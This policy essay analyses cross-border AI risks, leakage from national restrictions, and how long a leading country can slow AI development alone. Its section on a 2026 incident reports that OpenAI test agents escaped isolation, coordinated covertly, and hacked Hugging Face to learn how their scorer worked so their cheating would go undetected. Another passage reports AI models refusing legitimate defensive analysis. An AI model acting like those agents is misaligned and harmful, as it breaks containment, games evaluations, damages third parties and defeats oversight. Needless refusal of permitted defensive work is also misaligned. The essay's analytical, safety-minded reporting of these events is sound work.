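When a welfare office uses AI to decide who gets a benefit, or an employer uses it to decide who gets a job, the decisions affect residents of that country, and its government can order them to stop. Even if the software is foreign, the government can require tests before anyone uses it. What counts as unfair also varies between countries. An American hiring tool may have passed tests for racial discrimination without anyone checking how it treats different castes in India. Dennis and colleagues' "lower or mixed" rating for bias seems right, although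 a flaw in one popular model could affect decisions in dozens of countries, and small governments would benefit from sharing tests. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report leaves bias out to concentrate on risks at the frontier, so the omission is not evidence of how common or serious bias is.

Job loss is harder to classify. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the people who lose their jobs had no say in the decision, so their loss is a spillover. But the bank's customers may get a cheaper service, and the same jobs would be lost if the bank moved its calls to a cheaper country. Economists call this kind of loss, which reaches people through prices and demand, a pecuniary externality, and they don't usually treat it as a reason to restrict the activity. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) raises a different concern, that the gains and losses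 from automation may fall unevenly across groups. The main remedies, such as unemployment benefits, retraining and taxes, are national. A poor country that loses a large export industry may well need outside help to pay for them, but an international rule on how people build AI would be a roundabout way to provide it.

The evidence is best for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' security analyses show criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in real operations. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, discussed the case with two specialists. The model came from the United States and the attackers from China, so "country of origin" could mean either, and only the American side had much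 reason to stop them. These disclosures establish that the harm crosses borders, but they are less useful for estimating how much of it AI adds, since each company sees mainly its own users and skilled hackers could already carry out attacks without AI.

One of Hendrix's guests, Graham Webster of Stanford University, points out that the United States and China could already do each other great damage in cyberspace. Criminals and terrorists may now be able to do such damage too, and they threaten both countries. The other guest, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees that the two governments share this problem but expects them to do little about it before a major incident.

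It is uncertain whether AI helps enough with biological misuse to matter. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is much weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help. The tests may also miss dangers, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. There is far less doubt that the harm would cross borders if it happened. Covid-19 reached nearly every country, and a contagious pathogen designed with AI could do the same. A chemical weapon would mostly harm people near where it was released, although the model that helped with it could come from anywhere.

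The evidence on military AI is thinner still. Tran's examples are scenarios, such as a miscalculation in a nuclear command system that uses AI, or an automated response that escalates a small clash. The evidence that conditions for an accident are developing is stronger. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that governments are giving AI agents more access to sensitive military and intelligence systems without clear rules on the safeguards needed. National rules should help with accidents, because every government has a selfish reason to keep control of its own weapons. Governments have no similar reason to give up weapons that work as intended, and the people those weapons threaten have no vote. An agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would therefore probably be easier to reach than one limiting useful AI weapons.

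### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developer's intentions and the developer can't or doesn't stop it. The best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world.

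The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's internal messaging, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site and that its published software was clean. This finding probably mattered most to people abroad, because developers everywhere download files from Hugging Face, and an altered model could have spread to thousands of them before anyone noticed.

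Besides breaking into Hugging Face, the agents got into four accounts on four outside services, Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. One account belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Axios counted Modal among the hacked companies, but Hugging Face later clarified that the agents had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face.

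Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, but could not name the attacker. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In the meantime, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

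OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but they divided the work and achieved things none could have done alone. Many had received impossible tasks. They had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it wouldn't catch them. According to METR, some agents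 recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

METR's investigation is strong evidence about how the agents behaved, because the investigators had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details, though METR says that no important redactions went unexplained. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, explains in a summary with the same title that the extent of the security compromise was outside the investigators' remit. Public information about the damage therefore comes mostly from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

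The incident shows that agents can escape and do harm at a distance, but it is not an example of serious harm to another country. The agents picked targets that seemed useful for their task. Nothing about the attack depended on the target being American, so they could presumably have reached a server in another country the same way. But OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal are all American companies. Some of the data may have belonged to Hugging Face users in other countries, but the company did not identify any victims abroad in its disclosure.

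An American law requiring better isolation and monitoring during tests might have prevented the attack, wherever the target was, if OpenAI had complied. A country that regulates AI only when companies sell it there would have had much less influence. According to Greenblatt, the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no foreign regulator could have set conditions on its sale.

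A victim abroad would also have had more trouble afterwards. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and American investigators can question an American company directly. Investigators elsewhere would usually have had to ask for American help. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) points out that even within one country, it's unclear who is responsible for what an agent does.

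Anthropic also disclosed hacking incidents during security tests, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have been unusually careless. Dennis and colleagues rated incident monitoring as worth internationalising in 2024, and the case for it now looks even stronger. If a laboratory in one country discovers that its agents can escape a common test environment, laboratories in other countries need to know quickly, whether or not their governments are on good terms.

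### Benefits that cross borders

The benefits of AI also cross borders, and a restriction can reduce them along with the harm. A medicine that researchers in one country discover with the help of AI can treat patients in any country that approves it. Safety research can spread even faster. Any government or company can use METR's findings to improve its own monitoring. OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited, and JFrog fixed it for customers everywhere. Claude Mythos Preview helped to find security bugs in Firefox that were a danger to the browser's users in every country.

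The Hugging Face incident is a more awkward example. Hugging Face, an American company, had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what American AI had done during the attack. It first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model published by the Chinese company Z.ai, which helped it recover by completing in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

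If China had banned open-weight releases, Hugging Face would have lost this help, but criminals would have lost the model too. Nguyen thinks criminals gain first, because they need to find only one way in while defenders have to protect everything. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to benefit, since it could run a very large model on its own computers, which most hospitals and town councils could not do. But the company needed the model because the closed ones had refused to help. A government could recover some of the benefit by requiring providers to give verified defenders access to their best systems, and this would work across borders if defenders abroad qualified too.

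AI benefits some countries much more than others. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) attributes part of the problem to poor internet access and a lack of computing power and training. It adds that developers may be unwilling to export to countries with inconsistent or unsuitable rules. An international agreement that only restricts AI would address the harm such countries fear from abroad but would not help them get more of AI's benefits.

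Governments can regulate too little because they ignore harm to foreigners, which is the usual argument from externalities, but they can also regulate too much because they ignore benefits to foreigners. Suppose the United States restricted a type of model that was speeding up the search for a malaria drug. Nearly all the patients who had to wait longer would live in other countries, mostly in Africa, and an American government that counted only its own citizens would give the delay little weight.

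## Estimating how much risk a national restriction removes

When a government restricts an AI activity because of a risk that crosses borders, the effect on global risk depends on how much of the risk comes from that country, how much the restriction reduces that share, and how people elsewhere respond. It also depends on how countries' efforts combine. For some dangers, every country's precautions help a little, while for others a single careless country can undo what the rest have done.

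### How the efforts of different countries combine

Economists call safety from a shared danger a global public good, because nobody can exclude a country from it and one country's safety doesn't reduce another's. A country that does nothing still benefits when others act, so each country has a reason to leave the work to them. But how much one country can achieve alone varies. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply three patterns from the economics of public goods to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

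Under "aggregate effort", countries' contributions add up, as they did when countries phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Blomquist and colleagues give the AI example of joint work on standards for assessing safety. AI-assisted fraud is a simpler example because each scam has its own victims. If one country prevents a thousand scams, the world has a thousand fewer, unless the fraudsters move elsewhere.

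In a "weakest link" problem, everyone is only as safe as the least careful country allows. For example, a disease can start in a country that doesn't monitor outbreaks and spread to all the others. Blomquist and colleagues therefore suggest giving priority to basic safety and monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI. Open-weight releases fit this pattern well. If five countries forbid the release of models that could help somebody make a pathogen and a sixth allows it, people in all six can download those models.

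In a "single best shot" problem, the most successful effort decides the result for everybody. If one rocket deflects an asteroid, every country is saved, and a second rocket adds nothing. In AI, this might apply to a breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. If one laboratory worked out how to do this for frontier models, all the others could use the method.

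A national restriction is most useful when the total risk is the sum of each country's contribution. When the risk depends on the country with the weakest restrictions, a national restriction may achieve nothing until the last country joins. In "best-shot" problems, where the outcome depends on the most successful single effort, research funding matters much more than restrictions, and a large country may find it worthwhile to fund the research alone. Economists use the term "privileged group" for states that would gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever the others do.

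A safety technique reduces risk only where developers adopt it, so a best-shot discovery can still leave a weakest-link problem. Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues point out that better tools for understanding what happens inside a model could help somebody build a riskier one. This gives governments a reason to keep such discoveries to themselves.

### When risks add up

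Both this example and the next are illustrations with invented numbers. Suppose that one country causes 20% of a worldwide risk, such as AI-assisted fraud, and passes a law that halves its share. If nobody abroad reacted, world risk would fall by 10%. But a quarter of the reduction leaks, because some of the fraudsters set up elsewhere, so world risk falls by only 7.5%:

fall in world risk = share × cut × (1 − leakage) = 0.20 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.075

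A national law cannot remove more of the world's risk than the country's share, however well it is enforced. A complete ban with no leakage would still leave 80% of the risk. If the country's share were 60%, the original law with the same leakage would lower world risk by 22.5%. The relevant share depends on whom the law binds. For a rule on developers, it is the share of the harm involving models from that country, and for a rule on users, it is the share caused by people there. The United States probably has a much larger share of the harm involving its models than of the harm caused by people in the country.

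If leakage exceeded 100%, the law would make the world more dangerous. Leakage can also be negative, for instance if other countries see that the law works and copy it.

Evasion is a separate problem from leakage. If a fifth of the banned activity continues secretly at home, the actual cut is 40% rather than 50%, and world risk falls by 6%. A government that looks only at how many companies have registered or closed could easily miss the evasion.

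Analysts can also easily confuse leakage of activity with leakage of risk. Suppose a ban stops ten projects that each carry one unit of risk, and four of them restart in a country with weaker safeguards, where each carries two and a half units. Then 40% of the activity has moved, but the total risk is the same as before the ban. If the four projects instead restarted in a country with stronger safeguards than the first, less than 40% of the original risk could remain.

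### When any one failure harms everyone

Some disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control that spreads worldwide, would harm every country wherever they began. Suppose countries A and B each have a 10% chance of causing one over some period. The chance that both avoid it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance of at least one disaster is 19%.

| Situation | A's risk | B's risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
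|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| A restricts, B does nothing | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| A restricts, B speeds up | 2% | 16% | 17.7% |
| A's gain is gone | 2% | About 17.3% | 19% |

If A cuts its own risk to 2% and B carries on as before, the total falls by 7.2 percentage points. If B then takes advantage of A's restraint and its risk rises to 16%, the increase cancels about 82% of that reduction, leaving the total 1.3 points lower than at the start. A's citizens might reasonably ask whether this is worth what they gave up.

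The more countries there are, the less each one can reduce the overall risk alone. If six countries each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 46.9%, and the same cut by one country lowers it only to 42.1%. A small rise in risk in each of the other five, from 10% to about 11.5%, would cancel that reduction.

If all six countries made the same reduction, the total would fall by more than 35 points, to 11.4%, although six times the effect of one country acting alone would be only about 28 points. A country's precautions reduce the total more when the others are careful, because a disaster elsewhere is then less likely to make them pointless. The first country to make the reduction lowers the total by 4.7 points, and the last lowers it by 7.2. This is a good argument for an agreement, but it also means that a country that restricts early gets the least benefit from doing so.

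These calculations assume that the countries' failures are independent, which may not be true. Laboratories read the same research, and those in A and B might both rely on a safety technique that fails in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, B has a disaster in every situation where A does. The total risk then equals the larger of the two countries' risks, so it stays at 10% even after A cuts its own to 2%. This is a pure weakest-link pattern. The more the failures overlap, the lower the initial total risk, and the less one country can reduce it by acting alone.

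### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Nobody has measured leakage for a national restriction on AI, but Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT provided some evidence about evasion. Italy's data protection authority announced the ban on 31 March 2023 because it said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. The ban took effect the next day, and the authority lifted it in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

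*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses Italy's ban to study more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares the output of users in Italy with that of users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. If output changed only in Italy, the ban is the likely cause.

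They found no significant change in the Italians' overall output or its quality, although Italians did close fewer "issues", which are reported bugs and other open tasks. Less experienced programmers did better under the ban. They were about 10% more likely to record some output in its first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers may have wasted more of beginners' time than the right ones saved, or that it was a distraction. They judged experience by the age of a person's GitHub account, which is a rough measure. AI models are also far better at programming now, so a ban today would probably hurt productivity more.

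An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much more dramatic result, a fall in output of about 50% in the first two working days. That figure covered only software releases by users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and the broader measures of output showed no significant fall. The 2024 paper supersedes this version, so the 50% figure is no longer good evidence of how much a ban reduces output.

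The two economists also looked at how people got round the ban. The easiest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's index than the pattern in other EU countries would predict. The index is scaled to each country's own searches, so the points are not a percentage of all Italian searches. The effect faded over the next three days, probably because people had found what they wanted. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where users are, was about 9% higher over the week.

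*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban's effect on programmers, found a similar rise in VPN searches. It analyzes only the first week of the ban, because people who bypass a ban make its effect look smaller than it is.

None of this shows how many people kept using ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use, and they note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices. The small effect on output doesn't show this either. Programmers may have evaded the ban, but they may also have switched to GitHub Copilot, Claude or Bard, which were still available, or had little need for ChatGPT.

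For a government worried about dangerous uses, who evades a ban matters more than how many people do. A company with a legal department will usually comply, while a fraudster has good reason to spend ten minutes setting up a VPN. Blocking a service might therefore prevent a large share of its use but a much smaller share of the harm. The Italian ban worked better as a bargaining tool. OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian users, so it answered the authority's concerns within four weeks, and the authority didn't need to block every user to get that result.

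### How companies respond to national rules

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Companies can also leave the market. The game has four possible outcomes in any one country, and each affects a different part of the estimate.

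| Outcome | When it happens | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No local regulation | The harm seems small, enforcement costs too much, or companies have too much influence over the regulator | No cut |
| Compliance and local adaptation | Evasion would cost companies more than compliance | The full cut at home |
| Partial evasion | The government lacks the skill or the will to close loopholes | A smaller cut than the law suggests |
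| Market withdrawal | Compliance costs more than the market is worth | Less use at home, but development continues elsewhere |

There is some evidence of withdrawal. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty, and that Google and Meta had earlier left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. But a company may blame the regulator for a delay that also has commercial reasons, so these cases don't show exactly how much the rules mattered.

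If a company keeps a chatbot out of Europe, Europeans lose its benefits and avoid its direct risks. This isn't leakage in itself, because use elsewhere doesn't necessarily increase. But the company has still trained the model, so Europe is hardly any safer if the danger comes from the training or from what an attacker abroad can do with the model.

Relocation would be better evidence of leakage, but there seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its training abroad to escape an AI rule. This is only weak evidence that developers would stay, because most of them are in the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law to escape. Companies can also respond to a rule by building their next data centre elsewhere, which is much harder to notice than closing an existing one.

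The worry about relocation therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centres would encourage companies to move computing to places with lower taxes, and that less would move if several jurisdictions adopted the tax together. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, raises the concern that Britain's fairly small market could leave it open to "regulatory flight". It also argues that most of the economic gains from AI will probably come from using it rather than developing it. If so, a country that drives out a developer but can still buy its products loses less than one might expect, though the restriction also removes less risk than intended.

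When several countries regulate at once, Lancieri and colleagues again see four possible outcomes. Countries may keep different rules and accept some arbitrage in exchange for independence. They may harmonise their rules, as competition authorities partly did for mergers because a country that blocked a large international deal alone had too much to lose. One powerful market may set the standard for everyone (the Brussels effect). Or each country may insist so firmly on its own rules that companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

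Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. A government that ignores foreign products makes it easy for companies to avoid its rules by moving abroad, while one that shuts those products out splits the market. Lancieri and two coauthors expect fragmentation for the next few years, with some cooperation within blocs of friendly countries. They also warn that rules could converge because companies have persuaded governments everywhere to regulate lightly. Leakage would then be low, but the rules would also remove little risk.

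Lancieri and colleagues' stylised model doesn't attach probabilities to the outcomes and is most useful as a checklist. Before relying on a rule, a government can ask how much compliance and evasion would each cost a company, and how much the country's market is worth to it. Italy's ban ended in something close to compliance because OpenAI could answer the regulator's concerns and keep its Italian users. If the regulator had asked for something much more expensive, OpenAI might have left.

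### What carbon leakage suggests

Climate policy has the same problem, and there is much more research on it. If one country makes its factories pay for their emissions, production may move to countries where emissions are free. Economists have studied this mostly for emissions trading systems, in which the government caps total emissions and companies trade permits.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed this research. In 25 studies that used economic models to predict leakage, the estimates averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. Studies of what happened afterwards found leakage in particular places. Some investment moved to areas without the rules under the European system and China's pilot schemes. American states with carbon limits imported electricity from states without them. The evidence on trade in goods was mixed.

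*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) measured leakage through manufacturing trade in 14 sectors and 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3%, but the average was 14% because some combinations of country and industry leaked far more than the rest. Small open economies and industries such as basic metals had the highest rates.

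Applying these rates to the first example, where a country halves its 20% share of a risk, shows roughly how much leakage matters.

| Leakage rate | Source of the rate | Fall in world risk |
|---|---|---|
| −8% | Lowest model estimate for emissions trading | 10.8% |
| 3% | Median in manufacturing | 9.7% |
| 14% | Average in manufacturing | 8.6% |
| 27% | Average model estimate for emissions trading | 7.3% |
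| 90% | Highest model estimate for emissions trading | 1.0% |

At typical rates, leakage removes about a quarter of the benefit or less. The country's small share of the problem limits the benefit much more. If AI leaked like carbon, "our rivals will just do it instead" would usually be a poor objection to a national rule, and often a worse one than "we are too small to matter".

The climate research also suggests ways to reduce leakage. In the modelling studies, leakage fell by nearly five percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions covered. It was about nine points lower when the policy included a border tariff on carbon or a subsidy tied to output. In one model that Chen and colleagues discuss, leakage from Europe through lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins in. An agreement may therefore not need to include every country, as long as it includes the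 ones where the activity would otherwise go.

The type of policy matters too. Hemmerlé and colleagues found that carbon taxes and trading systems raised both the amount countries imported and the emissions behind each import, while support for clean technology tended to make imports cleaner. The AI equivalent of that support would be funding safety research that foreign developers can also use. Such funding wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system, but it is less likely than a ban to send AI development abroad.

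### Why AI may leak more or less than carbon

The main reason to expect less leakage is that a developer that wants to move a frontier training run out of the United States has far fewer countries to choose from than a cement company, which has dozens. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the vast majority of countries can't train or host frontier models.

Some governments can also regulate what their companies do abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, argues that the American companies running some of them may give Washington its second most far-reaching lever over AI development in other countries, after chip export controls. It adds that Washington would probably have to negotiate any authority over these centres with the host countries. Few other governments could do the same, so less activity may escape an American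 rule by moving abroad than would escape the same rule in Britain or Italy.

Technology can produce negative leakage as well. Carbon pricing encourages cleaner methods that companies elsewhere then adopt, and an AI rule that led to better safety tests could have the same effect. Followers in AI may also slow down if the leader releases fewer advances, because they would have less to copy.

However, AI use moves across borders much more easily than AI development. Unlike steel, which has to be shipped, a model can serve customers on another continent within a second, and the Italians needed only a VPN to get around their country's block. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that severe limits on access would push demand toward providers outside Western rules and toward unofficial use. The paper does not measure this effect, but it is plausible wherever a good open-weight model is available.

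Leakage can also occur within a country. Chen and colleagues count it as leakage when a carbon scheme covers only some companies in an industry and production shifts to the others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about AI rules that apply above a certain model size or amount of training compute, since developers can reorganise their work to stay just below the threshold.

The effect on the chip market could matter even more. When a carbon price leads one country to burn less coal, coal becomes cheaper and other countries burn more of it. A restriction on AI could shift chips abroad in the same way. If it led American companies to buy a quarter fewer AI chips, the chips they gave up would supply almost twice as much compute as China now gets, based on Epoch AI's estimates. Export controls would keep many of these chips out of China and manufacturers might produce fewer,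 but developers in other countries could buy some of the rest. A government that limits training at home should therefore consider who will get the chips its own companies no longer buy.

The biggest difference from carbon leakage is rivalry. Countries don't normally burn extra coal to get ahead of a neighbour that has cut back, so carbon leakage mostly comes from prices and costs. In AI, a government might see a rival's restraint as a chance to overtake it and spend more than it otherwise would have. It might also slow down. In the model of competing laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), one laboratory's restraint can have either effect on its rivals, depending on the size of the prize. But if a rival government responded with a large enough push, leakage could exceed 100%, which is higher than any of the carbon estimates. In the two-country example,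 this happens once B's risk passes 17.3%.

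## Estimating how long the leading country can slow down alone

A country with a lead can slow down for some time before anyone overtakes it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the United States use its lead this way. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within six to 12 months, a similar but more skilled swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought that delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on safety research.

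His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They need government support, because the law makes some kinds of coordination between competitors difficult.
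3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Until the third step succeeds, the democracies have to slow down alone. Amodei wants their slowdown to be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes and criticises this passage. If the democracies slow down by more than the American lead, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead, take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and perhaps dominate democracies militarily.

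Amodei used to be more pessimistic about slowing down. In an earlier interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China will jump ahead if America slows down "absolutely correct". Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that, as late as January 2026, Amodei thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on. The September essay keeps the argument but uses it to limit how much to slow down, and that limit can be roughly estimated with simple arithmetic.

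### From a lead to a delay

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and drops to a pace of *r*, where 1 is the normal pace and 0 is a complete pause. The follower continues at the normal pace. The gap then closes by 1 − *r* each month, so the two are level after

months to parity = L / (1 − r)

Each of those months delays the leader's progress by 1 − *r* months. Multiplying the two gives the total delay:

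total delay = (1 − r) × L / (1 − r) = L

If the leading country is eight months ahead and slows to half pace, the follower catches up after 16 months. The leader has made eight months of progress in that time instead of 16, so the delay is eight months. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after eight months, and the delay is again eight months. As Amodei claims, the total delay is the same whether the country uses up its lead quickly or slowly.

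The total delay is longer if the follower partly depends on the leader, for example by copying published methods or distilling the leader's models. If a share *d* of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, the follower's pace falls to (1 − *d*) + *dr* when the leader slows down. The gap then closes by only (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*) each month, and the total delay becomes *L* / (1 − *d*).

| Share that depends on the leader (*d*) | Leader's pace (*r*) | Follower's pace | Months to parity | Total delay |
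|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 8 months |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 32 | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 16 | 16 months |

For an eight-month lead to yield the extra year that Amodei hopes for, *d* would have to be one third. For it to yield two years, *d* would have to be two thirds. Nobody has measured *d*, and the dispute over distillation shows that guesses vary widely.

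### What the calculation leaves out

A follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that copying fades as the gap closes. In its model, a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The simple formula gives about 32 months if *d* is 0.81, and 12 months if *d* is 0.5. A government that measured copying today and put the figure into the formula could therefore badly overestimate how much time it had. However, Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the amount of copying to match, so the 12 months is an assumption rather than a finding.

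More encouragingly, the decline in copying also means that a modest slowdown might last much longer than the simple formula suggests. Under that formula, any slowdown eventually uses up the lead, but in Gan's model the follower overtakes only if the leader moves more slowly than the follower could through its own research. The follower would still need less time to catch up if the leader later stopped.

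How long the leader can slow down alone depends heavily on the follower's compute. If the follower were six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up 4.4 months after the leader halted. It would take less than six months because compute keeps growing, so the follower would have more of it than the leader had at the same stage.

The timing of the slowdown matters too. Gan finds that some rules can make the leading country's own development safer but still raise the risk to the world if the follower keeps racing. One such rule caps the risk developers may take each month, and another delays the use of new models for AI research. Both slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower may catch up at the most dangerous point.

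The second rule resembles one that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in November, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that such a rule would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months if it started in January 2027 and covered every improvement. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay that automation by about four weeks. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay it by only two or three days. These are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that if the United States alone adopted a 90-day rule, it could use up more than half of an eight-month lead.

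The calculation also treats the leading country as a single developer. A company that slows down alone will first lose ground to its domestic competitors, and Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most of the risk may remain if one major developer refuses to join. The leading country can use its lead to slow down only if its government, or an agreement among its companies, binds all its developers near the frontier.

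Finally, the normal pace may not be sustainable. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If a steadier pace avoids some of these setbacks, the actual loss from slowing down is less than 1 − *r* and could be zero. This is plausible for small slowdowns but hardly for a year-long pause.

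### What happens after parity

A lead in models is something a country can spend only once, whereas an advantage in compute helps it every month. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, so he thinks the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally good models. (This is roughly the square root of 3.5, and Gan assumes the same relationship.)

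If this is right, reaching parity would be less dangerous than Amodei's limit suggests. An American laboratory that had used up its whole lead could match the Chinese pace with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. The United States could also run far more copies of its models, which Parrack argues would let it deploy several AI defenders for every AI attacker.

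Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion by converting a tenfold advantage in compute into a lead of one to two years. China's actual lag is shorter, probably in part because Chinese developers copy, so a slowdown that left them less to copy would bring the lag closer to that estimate.

The argument depends on how each country divides its compute. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. If four Chinese laboratories of equal size merged, they would have slightly more compute than one leading American laboratory, and the United States would lose its advantage in research speed. A collapse of the export controls could have the same effect. More compute makes a slowdown more feasible as long as the United States can keep its advantage and use enough of it.

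### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

A leader that has time for precautions may not take them. The best-known model of this choice is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on it to study a proposal for companies to share extreme profits from AI.

Several teams compete to build transformative AI. Each has a capability, which is how fast it could go without any precautions, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it thinks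 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

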